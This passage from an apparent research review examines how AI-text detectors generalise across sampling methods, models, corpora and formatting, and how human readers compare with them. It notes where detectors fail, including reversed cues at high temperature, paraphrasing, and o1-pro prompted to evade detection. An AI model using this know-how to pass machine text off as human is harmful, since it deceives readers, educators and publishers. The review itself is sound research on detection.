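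The leading feature on PAN CLEF was the diversity of parts of speech, while the leading features on COLING-2025 were the number of paragraphs and the gzip ratio, which is a text's compressed size divided by its original size. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learned patterns specific to each dataset.

The paragraph count may again reflect line wrapping, because the program counts every non-empty stretch of text between line breaks as a paragraph. The human texts that the COLING classifier recognised had a median of 17 paragraphs and 212 words, or roughly 12 words per paragraph, which is about the length of a wrapped 76-character line. The machine texts it caught had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts it wrongly flagged as machine-generated.

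The comparison between PAN CLEF and COLING-2025 may use inconsistent measures of part-of-speech diversity. It defines this diversity as the entropy of the tags that mark nouns, verbs and so on. The average for human texts is about 2.3 in PAN CLEF but 12.0 in COLING-2025. An entropy of 12 would require at least 4,000 different tags, and English taggers use a few dozen at most. The COLING value looks more like a count of the different tags in a text. If so, part-of-speech diversity, the leading feature on PAN CLEF, was measured differently on COLING-2025, and its loss of importance there is hard to interpret.

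The COLING classifier was also weak. Its F1 of 0.80 is for machine text only, and always answering "machine" would have scored 0.77. In the error analysis, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%). Classifiers trained on PAN CLEF scored 0.67 to 0.77 on COLING-2025, no better than always answering "machine". The study still gives good evidence that a classifier can depend on line breaks, but weaker evidence about which features indicate machine authorship in general.

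### When the author stays the same

Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, studied how a text's score depends on the conditions in which it was written. The study used 1,882 Russian documents, of which 803 were human texts from before 2022 and 1,079 came from four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model wrote on 45 tasks with three kinds of instructions: a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief, and a request to avoid typical features of machine text. Kirichenko mainly compared texts by the same model on the same task.

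Texts written under instructions that asked for fewer machine-like features scored as less machine-like than texts from the neutral brief on three of four measures: an index of countable features, a trained classifier and the average surprise under a Russian language model. The fourth measure, a language model judge, rated them as slightly more machine-like.

The index fell by 1.77 points on a scale of 100. Its formatting features contributed −3.44 points and its style features +1.67, so without formatting the index would have risen and the conclusion would have been reversed. These contributions depend on the weights Kirichenko gave the features, but they show that formatting can determine the result of a score that is supposed to measure style.

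The human and machine texts also came from different sources. A classifier given only the name of each document's source had a median AUC of 1.0. One given 22 style features reached 0.997, and one given four formatting features reached 0.978. The style classifier may have scored well by picking up differences between sources, though these results don't prove that it did. Learning to identify those sources would not help a classifier with text from a new one. At the usual threshold, the source-only classifier typically labelled every human text from an unfamiliar source as machine-generated.

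Kirichenko removed the bold markers from a machine-written document. The cleaning program strips these markers anyway, so the full cleaned text was identical, character for character. But the program had also used the markers to count bold passages and recognise headings, so the count fell from 76 to zero and some headings became ordinary prose. In all six versions of the classifier that applied to this document, the estimated probability of machine origin fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23. This was an extreme case. Across 60 test documents, changing the markup reversed an average of 2.3% of the classifier's decisions.

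### Artifacts and real differences of style

An artifact can be told apart from a difference of style by asking whether the difference would remain if the human and machine texts were processed the same way. Differences in line wrapping would disappear, but the differences of style in GPABench2 and CHEAT would not. In those two datasets, the formatting features perform close to chance, while a classifier based on word counts scores at least 0.99. All the machine texts in both datasets came from ChatGPT, so these differences may not apply to every model.

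A phrase such as "Here is a 7 sentence abstract" is strong evidence that a model wrote the text, because a human author would have no reason to include it. But anyone trying to pass off the abstract as their own would delete the phrase, so a benchmark that keeps it makes detection look easier than it is.

A difference that survives identical processing may still come from the assignment rather than the author. In Kirichenko's study, the strict editorial brief raised the index by 3.3 points over the neutral brief, with the same model and task. The rise disappeared when the formatting features were left out. A person following a publisher's template might score as more machine-like for the same reason, though the study didn't test this on human writers. Its classifier did wrongly flag human scientific texts more often than human texts overall, with median rates of 6.6% and 3.8%. All the scientific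 texts were formal, so the study can't separate the effect of formal writing from that of the genre.

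## How well detectors transfer across sampling methods, models and sources

A detector's accuracy on text like its training data poorly predicts its accuracy on other text. To measure the difference, researchers train a detector on one kind of text, test it on another, and arrange the results in a grid with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) builds such grids by varying the prompt, the model or the dataset. For example, a detector trained on scientific abstracts by a Llama model is tested on abstracts by other models and, separately, on news, reviews and answers by the same Llama model. Some of the earliest grids varied only the sampling method.

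### Three sampling methods, one model

Ippolito and colleagues trained one BERT detector on each of their three kinds of GPT-2 Large text, and a fourth on an equal mix. They tested every detector on 192-token passages of each kind, using the same human text for comparison each time.

| Training text | Tested on top-k, k = 40 | Tested on nucleus, p = 0.96 | Tested on untruncated |
|---|---|---|---|
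| Top-k | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Nucleus | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Untruncated | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Equal mix | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

Detectors trained on top-k text fail on untruncated text, and vice versa, even though all of it came from the same model. (The lowest accuracy is 42.5% in the paper's text but 43.8% in its table.) Only the detector trained on nucleus-sampled text does reasonably well on all three kinds. Its average accuracy across them is 79.6%, slightly better than the 78.4% from training on the mix.

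### A misplaced threshold or a reversed cue

An accuracy near 50% can come from two different failures, which accuracy alone can't distinguish. Suppose a detector labels a text as machine-generated when its score is above 0.5. If unfamiliar machine texts score 0.3 and human texts score 0.1, the detector labels everything human and is right half the time. It still ranks machine texts above human ones, so lowering the threshold to 0.2 would fix it. If the machine texts score 0.1 and the human texts 0.3, the accuracy is again 50%, but the ranking is reversed, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make every label wrong.

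Ippolito and colleagues suspect that the detectors are poorly calibrated. As evidence, they report the average probability of "machine-generated" that each detector predicts across a test set, which should be about 50% because half the texts are human. The top-k detector averaged 60.9% on the test set with top-k text, 27.9% on the one with nucleus samples and 14.5% on the one with untruncated samples.

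These averages become more informative in combination with the accuracies. Let h be the share of human texts that a detector flags, m the share of machine texts it flags, A its accuracy and P its average prediction. If most predictions are close to 0 or 1, then on a balanced test set P is about (h + m)/2 and A is (1 − h + m)/2, which gives

m ≈ P + A − ½ and h ≈ P − A + ½

The table below applies this to the published figures.

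| Training text | Human flagged | Top-k flagged | Nucleus flagged | Untruncated flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 21% | about 100% | 35% | 8% |
| Nucleus | 20% | 78% | 83% | 77% |
| Untruncated | 7–10% | 5% | 36% | 70% |

These estimates can be checked by comparing the values of h from each column of the original grid, which should agree because the human texts are the same. For the top-k detector, all three values are 21%.

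The detector trained on top-k text flags untruncated machine text less often than human writing. A misplaced threshold doesn't explain this by itself, because the flag rates are in the wrong order at the threshold in use. The reversal probably occurs because top-k text has fewer rare words than human writing, while untruncated text has more. A detector that has learned to treat a shortage of rare words as a sign of machine text will score untruncated text as more human than human writing. The result is less clear for the detector trained on untruncated text, which flags 5% of top-k text and 7–10% of human text. Those rates are close, and the threshold could explain some of the detector's failure. AUC figures for the same cells would show how far each reversal extends across thresholds.

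One caption in the paper conflicts with this reading. According to the caption, the top-k detector mistakes machine text for human text more often than the reverse, but an average prediction of 60.9% implies that it more often mistakes human text for machine text. The caption is probably wrong, because the averages fit the accuracies.

### OpenAI's larger grid

OpenAI ran a larger version of the experiment in 2019. It used RoBERTa detectors, 510-token texts, four sizes of GPT-2 and the same three sampling methods, which gave a 12-by-12 grid. The part below covers only the 774-million-parameter model, which Ippolito and colleagues used.

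| Training text | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus | Tested on untruncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 99.3% | 77.8% | 50.6% |
| Nucleus | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Untruncated | 81.1% | 87.4% | 98.2% |

The pattern is similar, but accuracies are generally higher. To score 99.3% on top-k text, the top-k detector can't have flagged more than 1.4% of human texts, so its 50.6% on untruncated text means it caught less than 3% of the machine texts there. It called almost everything human, and we can't tell from the accuracy which group it scored lower. The detector trained on untruncated text scored 81.1% on top-k text, compared with 47.8% for its counterpart in the BERT experiment. Longer texts may explain some of this difference. OpenAI's text also had no human first token, which makes top-k text easier to recognise.

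Detectors trained on top-k text from the largest GPT-2 model scored between 50.0% and 50.5% on untruncated text from all four model sizes, while those trained on its nucleus-sampled text scored between 94.4% and 97.1% on all twelve combinations of model size and sampling method. Detectors transferred better from larger models to smaller ones than the other way round. A detector trained on untruncated text from the 774-million-parameter model scored 98.5% on top-k text from the smallest model but only 66.2% on top-k text from the largest.

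Training on nucleus samples probably transfers best because they use rare words about as often as people do. Top-k text uses rare words less often than people do and untruncated text uses them more often, so a detector trained on either can rely on a cue that is reversed in the other. That cue is nearly absent from nucleus samples, so a detector trained on them has to use others. It might learn that words improbable in context are missing, which is also true of top-k text, or that small errors build up, which is also true of untruncated text.

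OpenAI's nucleus data also had the advantage of variety. Its samples used values of p drawn evenly from 0.8 to 1, so they ranged from heavily truncated to almost untruncated, and training on them was already a form of mixed training. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because nucleus training also transferred best for Ippolito and colleagues, who used a single value of 0.96.

### New architectures and new corpora

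In *Real or Fake?*, Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019) studied how changing the text generator affects detection. They used collections of fiction, news and Wikipedia articles, and trained their own generators on each. Every test passage had 160 tokens. A generator wrote only 20 or 40 of them, using top-k sampling with k = 10, and the rest was human-written context. This made the task harder than classifying a wholly generated passage.

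Detectors lost little accuracy when the generator's architecture changed, but much more when the corpus changed. On Wikipedia text, a detector trained against a small Transformer scored 87.9% on that kind of generator and 86.5% on a convolutional network. A detector trained against the convolutional network fell from 92.9% to 81.2% when tested on the Transformer.

| Training corpora | Tested on books | Tested on news | Tested on Wikipedia |
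|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 91.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| News | 60.6% | 88.4% | 65.5% |
| Wikipedia | 70.9% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| The two corpora not tested | 73.5% | 73.6% | 68.3% |
| All three | 90.4% | 88.5% | 80.9% |

Training on all three corpora restored the accuracy, and on Wikipedia, the smallest collection, it worked better than training on Wikipedia alone. Bakhtin and colleagues also see a large benefit from training on two corpora and testing on the third, but it is large only in comparison with training on the worse of the two. Compared with training on the better one, the gain is at most 3 points, and on news it is zero. Pooling therefore improves transfer mainly when the training data includes text from the test corpus.

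The experiment can't show whether the human text or the machine-generated text causes the problem, because changing the corpus changed both the human passages and the generator's training text.

Bakhtin and colleagues also tested their detector on OpenAI's GPT-2 dataset, whose corpus, generator and often sampling method were new to it. On top-k text, its score ranged from 93.3% for the smallest model to 79.2% for the largest. On text sampled without truncation, it scored at most 66.0%. Its training examples all came from top-k sampling, so this looks like the same failure as in the BERT grid. After further training on text from the smallest GPT-2, generated with both sampling methods, the detector scored 90.2% on the largest model's top-k text and 91.8% on its untruncated text.

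Bakhtin and colleagues gave their detector blocks of random text, and it rated them as more human than real writing. Replacing a word or swapping two neighbouring words near either end of a real passage also made the detector rate the passage as more human. They conclude that the detector had learned only the regularities of generated text and treats any text without them as human. Such a detector is likely to label machine text from an unfamiliar method as human, which helps to explain the results above.

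### One Llama model at 37 settings

Dubois and colleagues made the most detailed study of sampling. They took 2,000 human texts and their prompts from RAID, and used their Llama model to write a counterpart to each text at each of 37 sampling settings. They trained a separate RoBERTa detector for each setting on half the texts, then used the other half to test it on all the other settings. The table gives average accuracies for groups of settings.

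| Training text | Temp. below 1 | Untruncated | Temp. above 1 | Repetition penalty | Top-k | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temp. below 1 | 95% | 79% | 63% | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| Untruncated | 88% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 92% | 87% |
| Temp. above 1 | 52% | 61% | 95% | 88% | 54% | 52% |
| Repetition penalty | 57% | 70% | 98% | 96% | 60% | 57% |
| Top-k | 95% | 89% | 68% | 76% | 95% | 95% |
| Nucleus | 93% | 77% | 61% | 65% | 89% | 93% |
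| Mix of all settings | 96% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 95% | 96% |

Low temperatures, top-k and nucleus sampling make text more predictable, and a detector trained on one of them usually recognises text from the others. High temperatures and repetition penalties make text less predictable, and detectors transfer poorly between the two groups of settings. Untruncated text falls between the groups and is the best single training set here. Training on nucleus samples works less well than in the GPT-2 experiments, probably because p went as low as 0.3, which makes the text far more predictable than human writing.

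Training on a mix of sampling settings almost removes the problem, with an accuracy of at least 95% at every setting. Training on a mix of only the most human-like settings still gave an average accuracy of 94%, although accuracy dropped to 87% at temperature 1.2 and 80% at 1.3.

Dubois and colleagues then replaced the human-written BBC news articles in the test with articles from another collection, CCNews, and average accuracy fell to 72%. If the detector still caught about 96% of the machine texts, it must have flagged roughly half of the new human articles as machine-generated. News made up only about a tenth of the training texts, which probably contributed to the drop. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the detector had mostly overfitted the human texts in its training data.

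All 37 test sets in the grid used the same human sources as the training data. A detector that had merely learned to recognise those sources would seem to transfer across sampling methods, since it could label everything else as machine-generated. That might be why no figure in the grid is below 50%, and why untruncated training works so much better here than with GPT-2. Kirichenko makes a related criticism of the whole field, that researchers take human text from whatever source is available and generate machine text to match, without controlling or varying the conditions in which people wrote. Even a dataset with dozens of generators may have only a few human sources.

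### How Binoculars fails at high temperatures

Zero-shot detectors have no training set to overfit, but their performance also depends on the sampling method. Dubois and colleagues tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT under favourable conditions, using the generator itself and its Instruct version as the scoring models. The table shows AUC for some of the settings.

| Setting | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
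|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 0.992 | 0.920 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.071 | 0.444 |

Unlike accuracy, AUC can distinguish a detector that has lost the cue from one that ranks texts in the wrong order. At temperature 1.1, Binoculars still separates human from machine text almost perfectly, but it ranks the machine text as more likely to be human. Fast-DetectGPT is closer to having lost the cue altogether, at least under the repetition penalty.

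The cat example from earlier shows how the Binoculars ratio can go wrong. With one model in both roles, the denominator is the expected surprise of an untruncated draw, 1.38. At temperature 0.7, the average surprise of the drawn tokens is 1.15, for a ratio of 0.83. At temperature 1.3, it is 1.55, for a ratio of 1.12. A high ratio is supposed to indicate a human author. Correcting for context doesn't help, because the tokens are more surprising than the model expects from the context.

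Dubois and colleagues correlated several measures with AUC across the settings to find which property of the text best predicts failure. For Binoculars, perplexity was a mediocre predictor (−0.46). The average entropy of the main scoring model was much better (−0.91), and so was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two scoring models (−0.85). This divergence measures their disagreement as the extra surprise from using one model's predictions in place of the other's. How far a sampling method had changed the generator's distribution hardly predicted AUC, since extreme truncation changes it greatly and is very easy to detect.

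They argue that odd text makes the two scoring models disagree, and that the detectors label text as human when disagreement is strong. The correlations are convincing, but the causal claim is less convincing for Binoculars, because disagreement increases the denominator of its score, which by itself lowers the score and pushes a text towards the machine label. Disagreement seems more likely to be a side effect of unlikely tokens, which raise the numerator and also create strange contexts in which the two models' predictions diverge.

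Dubois and colleagues tried to fix both detectors by replacing the main model's predictions with an average over all 37 settings. This helped slightly in most settings, but at temperature 1.1 the AUC of Binoculars rose only from 0.020 to 0.034. Mixing settings worked far better for the trained detector, which can learn to flag text that is either too predictable or too surprising.

Much of the text behind these reversals is poor. Average perplexity was 14 for human text, 108 for text generated with the mildest repetition penalty, 612 at temperature 1.1 and over 14,000 at 1.3. Binoculars rates the highest-temperature output as more human than human writing, although Dubois and colleagues describe it as nonsense and a reader would reject it at once.

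### RAID and the limits of a fixed benchmark

The large shared benchmarks hardly varied the sampling method before RAID appeared in 2024. For RAID, Dugan and colleagues tested 12 ready-made detectors, including the commercial product GPTZero, on text from four decoding strategies: always taking the most likely token or sampling without truncation, each with and without a repetition penalty. The table shows the share of machine texts that four of the detectors caught, at thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts.

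| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral, base | MPT, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 detector, large version | 96.3% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| HC3 detector | 36.7% | 66.1% | 30.0% | 17.7% | 17.8% |
| Binoculars | 68.9% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 45.2% |
| GPTZero | 38.8% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 28.9% | 24.8% |

Some of these differences come from sampling rather than the models. A repetition penalty reduced detection by up to 38 points, but it was applied only to open models such as Mistral and MPT, because OpenAI's interface for ChatGPT and GPT-4 offered no comparable setting.

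Within news alone, Binoculars caught 100% of GPT-4's most predictable text but only 0.1% of the text Mistral generated with sampling and a penalty. RADAR's results varied as much with the kind of text: it caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews. A detector that scored text at random would have caught 5% at these thresholds, so the 0.1% and 0.4% rates suggest a reversed cue, as in the Llama experiment.

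The results were very different in a competition based on RAID, described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Nine teams could train on text from all the models, kinds of text and decoding strategies in the test. The best detector, based on a small relative of RoBERTa, caught 99.4% of machine texts at the same 5% false-alarm rate, against 79.0% for Binoculars. One detector can evidently learn to detect text from many generators at once, which was not obvious in 2019.

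The organisers caution that detectors still generalise poorly to unseen models and domains, and that RAID's formatting differences might have made the task easier. After they removed the most obvious differences by hand, the score of a RoBERTa detector fell from 92.7 to 89.7. Formatting therefore explains a little of the success, though this cleaning could easily have missed subtler differences.

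### Imitations of famous authors

A reversal can also occur without an unusual temperature or a penalty. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained three small models on passages by each of seven authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Plato. The models then continued the first 30 tokens of other passages by the same author. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.99 on ChatGPT text from the M4 collection to 0.33 on imitations by a Llama model, 0.18 on those by Phi-4 and 0.09 on those by Qwen3-4B. The AUC of GLTR's entropy test rose from 0.26 on the ChatGPT text to 0.76 on the Qwen imitations.

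Gao and colleagues call this a feature-inversion trap and looked for the feature responsible. They ran texts through GPT-2 and recorded its internal activations, which are long lists of numbers. For ordinary text, let g be the activations of a machine text minus those of a human one, and let s be the same difference for the literary passages. They searched for the direction w, of length 1, that makes the sum over many examples of

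(w · g)(w · s)

as negative as possible. Along such a direction, machine text lies on one side of human text in ordinary writing and on the other side in literary imitation. The solution is a standard calculation, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the differences.

Across 45 subsets of the data, the position of machine text relative to human text along this direction predicted the AUC of six of the seven detectors well, with rank correlations below −0.77. Further tests suggested that the direction is related to diversity. The imitations were more varied and less coherent than ordinary machine text, while the detectors rely on human text being more varied than machine text.

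That account fits the sampling results above, but the literary experiment may have a simpler explanation. The models that score the text have probably seen these famous books in training, which would make Austen's own sentences unusually predictable, and so more machine-like, whatever the imitations were like. The effect was milder for imitations of ordinary bloggers, whose posts the scoring models are less likely to have seen in training, with Fast-DetectGPT's AUC ranging from 0.58 for GPT-4o to 0.99 for a Qwen model. But larger models wrote the blog imitations from a few examples in the prompt, without further training, so the authors' fame is not the only difference between the two experiments.

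Gao and colleagues suggest trained detectors as a practical remedy. These can detect imitations well when trained on similar text, but their transfer to other kinds of writing is still limited.

### Detectors trained on many generators

The most ambitious version of mixed training so far is MELD, a detector from Li, Wan and colleagues (2026). Its training data has 10.3 million examples, with text from 78 generators grouped into seven families such as GPT and Llama. For each family, the detector learns a separate test to tell it from human writing, and all families count equally, so a common generator can't outweigh a rare one. Li and colleagues also paired human passages from scientific papers with machine rewrites of the same content, to keep the detector from using the subject as a cue. They varied line breaks and other formatting in both classes during training, and the finished detector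 strips most formatting before it scores a text.

MELD was tested on new text from four recent chat models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, that had contributed no training data. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the paired human texts, it caught 99.7% of the machine texts. ModernBERT-Detect, an earlier trained detector, caught 95.5%, Fast-DetectGPT 17.0% and Binoculars 0.6%. MELD also caught about 98% of the texts from two DeepSeek models, although its training data included no models from that family. At least with training data this broad, a detector can do better on unseen models than the RAID paper suggested.

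The DeepSeek test changed little besides the generator, since the models rewrote the same kind of scientific passages by the same procedure as in training. A test on an entirely different collection is harder. MELD's AUC was at least 0.99 on four of five public datasets that Li and colleagues had kept out of training. On the fifth, M4GT, MELD's AUC was 0.775 and ModernBERT-Detect's was 0.769.

In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), every type of detector lost 5 to 30 points of AUC when trained on one collection of questions and answers and tested on another. In one direction of transfer, a fine-tuned RoBERTa still reached 0.966, while a classifier built on simple text features reached 0.634. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) reports that when both the model and the kind of text were unseen in training, average macro-F1 ranged from 43.3%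 on SQuAD (based on Wikipedia passages) to 81.1% on SciGen (scientific descriptions).

Testing a detector only on machine text can mislead, because a detector that labels nearly everything machine-generated will miss very little from any model. Pudasaini and colleagues tested their feature-based classifiers on three unseen models without any human text. The classifier trained on PAN CLEF missed 23.3% of the texts from GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those from DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The one trained on COLING-2025 missed 3.4%, 3.5% and 18.4% respectively. Its lower miss rate on GPT-5.2 doesn't establish that it is better at detecting that model's text, since the test didn't measure how many human texts it would have flagged.

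Li and colleagues avoid this by fixing the false-alarm rate, but they set a new threshold using the human texts in each test collection. A user checking a different kind of writing has to do the same, which requires a sample of texts known to be human-written. With a stored threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, MELD flagged 1.6% of the human texts in their validation data and 5.5% of those with up to 192 words.

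## Whether detector scores follow human judgements of text

A developer who uses a detector's score to measure quality assumes that readers find the texts it rates as human convincing or good. Ippolito and colleagues tested part of this assumption by giving people the same task as their BERT detectors.

### Students, crowd workers and BERT

The study used 150 passages of web text and 150 passages from GPT-2 Large, 50 from each of three sampling methods. A rater read the first 16 tokens of a passage and judged it "definitely" or "possibly" human or machine. The excerpt then repeatedly doubled in length, up to the full 192 tokens, and the rater could revise the answer each time.

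Crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, scored about 50% even on full passages. They passed 83% of the attention checks, so carelessness can't fully explain the low score. Ippolito and colleagues then tested 22 university students, who first went through ten examples as a group. The students averaged 71.4% on full passages. The best raters reached 85% or higher, but no student above 85% labelled more than 14 passages, so luck may account for some of those scores.

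| Sampling method | Students | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% |
| Untruncated | 71% | 79% |

The machine-generated text that students found hardest to spot was the easiest for BERT to detect. Ippolito and colleagues attribute this to top-k sampling, which removes improbable words. Those words often lead to the odd phrases and contradictions that people notice, so removing them makes the text more fluent. It also makes common words too common, which a classifier can detect but people don't notice. Ippolito and colleagues suggest that to fool people, a generator might need a p well below the range in which GROVER's articles were hardest to detect, and this would make its text easier for a classifier to detect.

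The paper describes a general trend in which people get better and classifiers get worse as a sampler allows more unlikely words. Three samplers are too few to establish such a trend. The students also did 6 points better on nucleus samples than on untruncated ones, which is the reverse of the trend, though with about 75 to 90 judgements per sampler this gap could be chance. Which of these two samplers BERT detects better depends on whether one uses accuracy or AUC. The results support only a contrast between top-k and the other two samplers, and the 13-point gap between top-k and nucleus samples is probably real.

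There is less evidence about what the students noticed, and it comes mainly from a few passages on which at least two students agreed with each other but not with BERT. They recognized some machine passages by topic drift and false statements, including one passage that described Atlanta as the "information hub of the nation's capital". They also mistook some human passages for machine text because removing the HTML had left remnants, so collection artifacts can mislead people too.

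Two randomly chosen students agreed on only 59% of passages, as we would expect from two people who are each right 71.4% of the time and make unrelated mistakes (0.714² + 0.286² = 0.59). If the students' mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote of five would have been right about 85% of the time.

### Quality ratings for the same model

None of this shows that top-k text was better. Readers can find a paragraph dull even if they think a human wrote it, and can enjoy an answer they know came from a chatbot. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) studied quality directly in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, using a GPT-2 model of the same size. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test rated 30-token continuations of 48 prompts, five at a time, on a scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The study produced over 38,000 paired comparisons.

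Readers gave untruncated sampling the worst ratings of any ordinary sampling method, and their ratings generally rose as the settings became more cautious. Untruncated text was also the hardest for BERT to detect, as measured by accuracy. The two studies used passages of very different lengths, so this comparison is loose.

Zhang and colleagues found that human ratings of a continuation rose with its log probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. In their examples, a continuation at −229 is gibberish, one at −86 is reasonable, and one at −23 repeats the prompt. A detector that treats predictable text as machine-made would put the gibberish at the human end of its scale and the reasonable continuation in the middle. The Binoculars detector mistook nonsensical high-temperature text for human writing.

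### HUSE

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, combined human ratings and model probabilities in a single measure called HUSE. They started from the best possible classifier. If people produce a text with probability h and the model produces it with probability m, and half of all texts come from each, the chance that a person wrote it is

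h / (h + m)

If people would write a certain headline for a news story 2 times in 1,000 and a model would write it 6 times in 1,000, the chance that a person wrote it is 2/8, or 25%. The best classifier therefore labels it as machine-made, however good the headline is.

The model gives m directly. To estimate h, 20 crowd workers rated how typical each sentence was. On Reddit comments, these ratings correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of how often a comment occurred. For each task, Hashimoto and colleagues took 100 human and 100 machine sentences and classified each as human or machine by its 16 nearest neighbours in average rating and log probability per word. HUSE is twice the error rate, so it is 0 when the classifier is always right and 1 when it does no better than chance. The table gives the error rates, where 50% is chance.

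| Task and temperature | Error with ratings alone | Error with ratings and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 1.0 | 29% | 26.5% |
| Headlines, 0.7 | 46% | 13% |
| Chat replies, 1.0 | 28% | 28% |
| Chat replies, 0.7 | 46% | 24.5% |
| Story endings, 1.0 | 7.5% | 3% |

Lowering the temperature made the generated headlines almost impossible to tell from human-written ones by their ratings, but halved the error of the classifier that also used probability. The GPT-2 study found the same reversal, but here people rated the text directly. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the reversal to lost diversity. They define a diversity score as 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q, where HUSE-Q is twice the classifier's error with ratings alone. For headlines, the score was 0.34 (1 + 0.26 − 0.92) at temperature 0.7 and 0.95 at temperature 1.

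In one example, the human headline for a story about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, was "NFL's Bills shake up front office". That headline and the model's clumsier one both got a rating of 4.3, but the classifier could separate them because the model was very unlikely to write "front office".

Typicality is an imperfect measure of quality, since a cliché is typical by definition. The two signals don't always conflict, however. The story endings were so poor that the ratings alone were enough to identify nearly all of them as machine-generated.

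### True and false text in the same style

Readers may also want a text to be true, but Schuster and colleagues showed that GROVER's detector was much worse at recognising false statements than machine-made ones. They attribute this to language models writing true and false sentences in the same way, whereas people tend to change their style when they lie. In another test, they trained the detector on New York Times articles cut off after 500 words, some with one sentence added by GPT-2. It then identified the articles with an added sentence 95% of the time.

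Schuster and colleagues also gave the true-or-false task to two volunteers, using about 100 of GROVER's answers to questions about the news. The first had only the text, like the detector, and got an F1 score of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. The second could look things up and got 0.84. With only one person in each condition, the exact scores mean little, but one would expect the second volunteer to do better, because truth depends on facts outside the text that even a better reader of style would lack.

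People did better than the detector when the evidence was in the article itself. For articles with two inverted statements, people scored 0.74 and the detector scored 0.53, although people saw the negations highlighted. They still accepted 41% of the altered articles as real.

### Readers who know the models' habits

Later studies with ordinary readers mostly agree with the Mechanical Turk result. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people were 50–52% accurate at telling machine-written personal profiles from human ones. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study of 63 university lecturers who correctly identified 57% of machine texts and 64% of human ones.

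Some readers detect machine-generated text far better than others. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid five freelancers, most of them editors or writers, to judge 300 non-fiction articles in five rounds of 60. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. In the last round, o1-pro wrote the machine articles with instructions for evading detection, based on clues the five readers had described. The table shows the share of machine articles that each detector caught.

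| Detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, evading | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five readers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Weakest reader | 86.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 2% |
| Pangram (commercial) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 2% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 93.3% | 60.0% | 73.3% | 6.7% | 1.3% |

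The majority vote was wrong about one article in 300. Four other readers, who rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing, caught 56.7% of the machine-generated articles in the first round and wrongly flagged about half of the human-written ones.

Russell and colleagues selected the five annotators by their scores, although the paper's title presents the result as true of frequent users in general. One came from a pilot study. Of ten further recruits with similar experience, five passed a short trial on difficult articles, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the full first round. The first-round results therefore partly reflect this selection. The other four rounds used new articles, so they don't have this problem.

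The readers explained their judgements by statistical cues as well as by meaning. They mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, and grammar and punctuation in 24.8%. They looked for words such as "crucial" and "testament", lists of exactly three items, and the pattern "not only ... but also". One reader noticed the names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles. A program could count all of these features, but originality (23.7%) and lifelike quotations (22.3%) would be harder to count. Factual accuracy was not a significant cue, so Russell and colleagues didn't investigate it.

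The readers also made the same kinds of mistakes as trained detectors. One reader, who relied heavily on ChatGPT's favourite words and had never used Claude, caught 80% of the machine articles in the Claude round and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. The weakest reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author and judged nearly everything by o1-pro, which uses both, to be human-written.

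In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 language-technology researchers and students working in nine languages distinguished human from machine text with an average accuracy of 87.6%. In most tasks they saw one text of each kind side by side and had to pick the human one, which made the task easier. They noticed that machine text had fewer concrete details and cultural references, but also more bullet points and Markdown symbols. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the plain formatting of the human texts may come from how they were collected. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader correctly classified 108 of 120 research introductions written by people or by Claude.

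### Do readers prefer what detectors call human?

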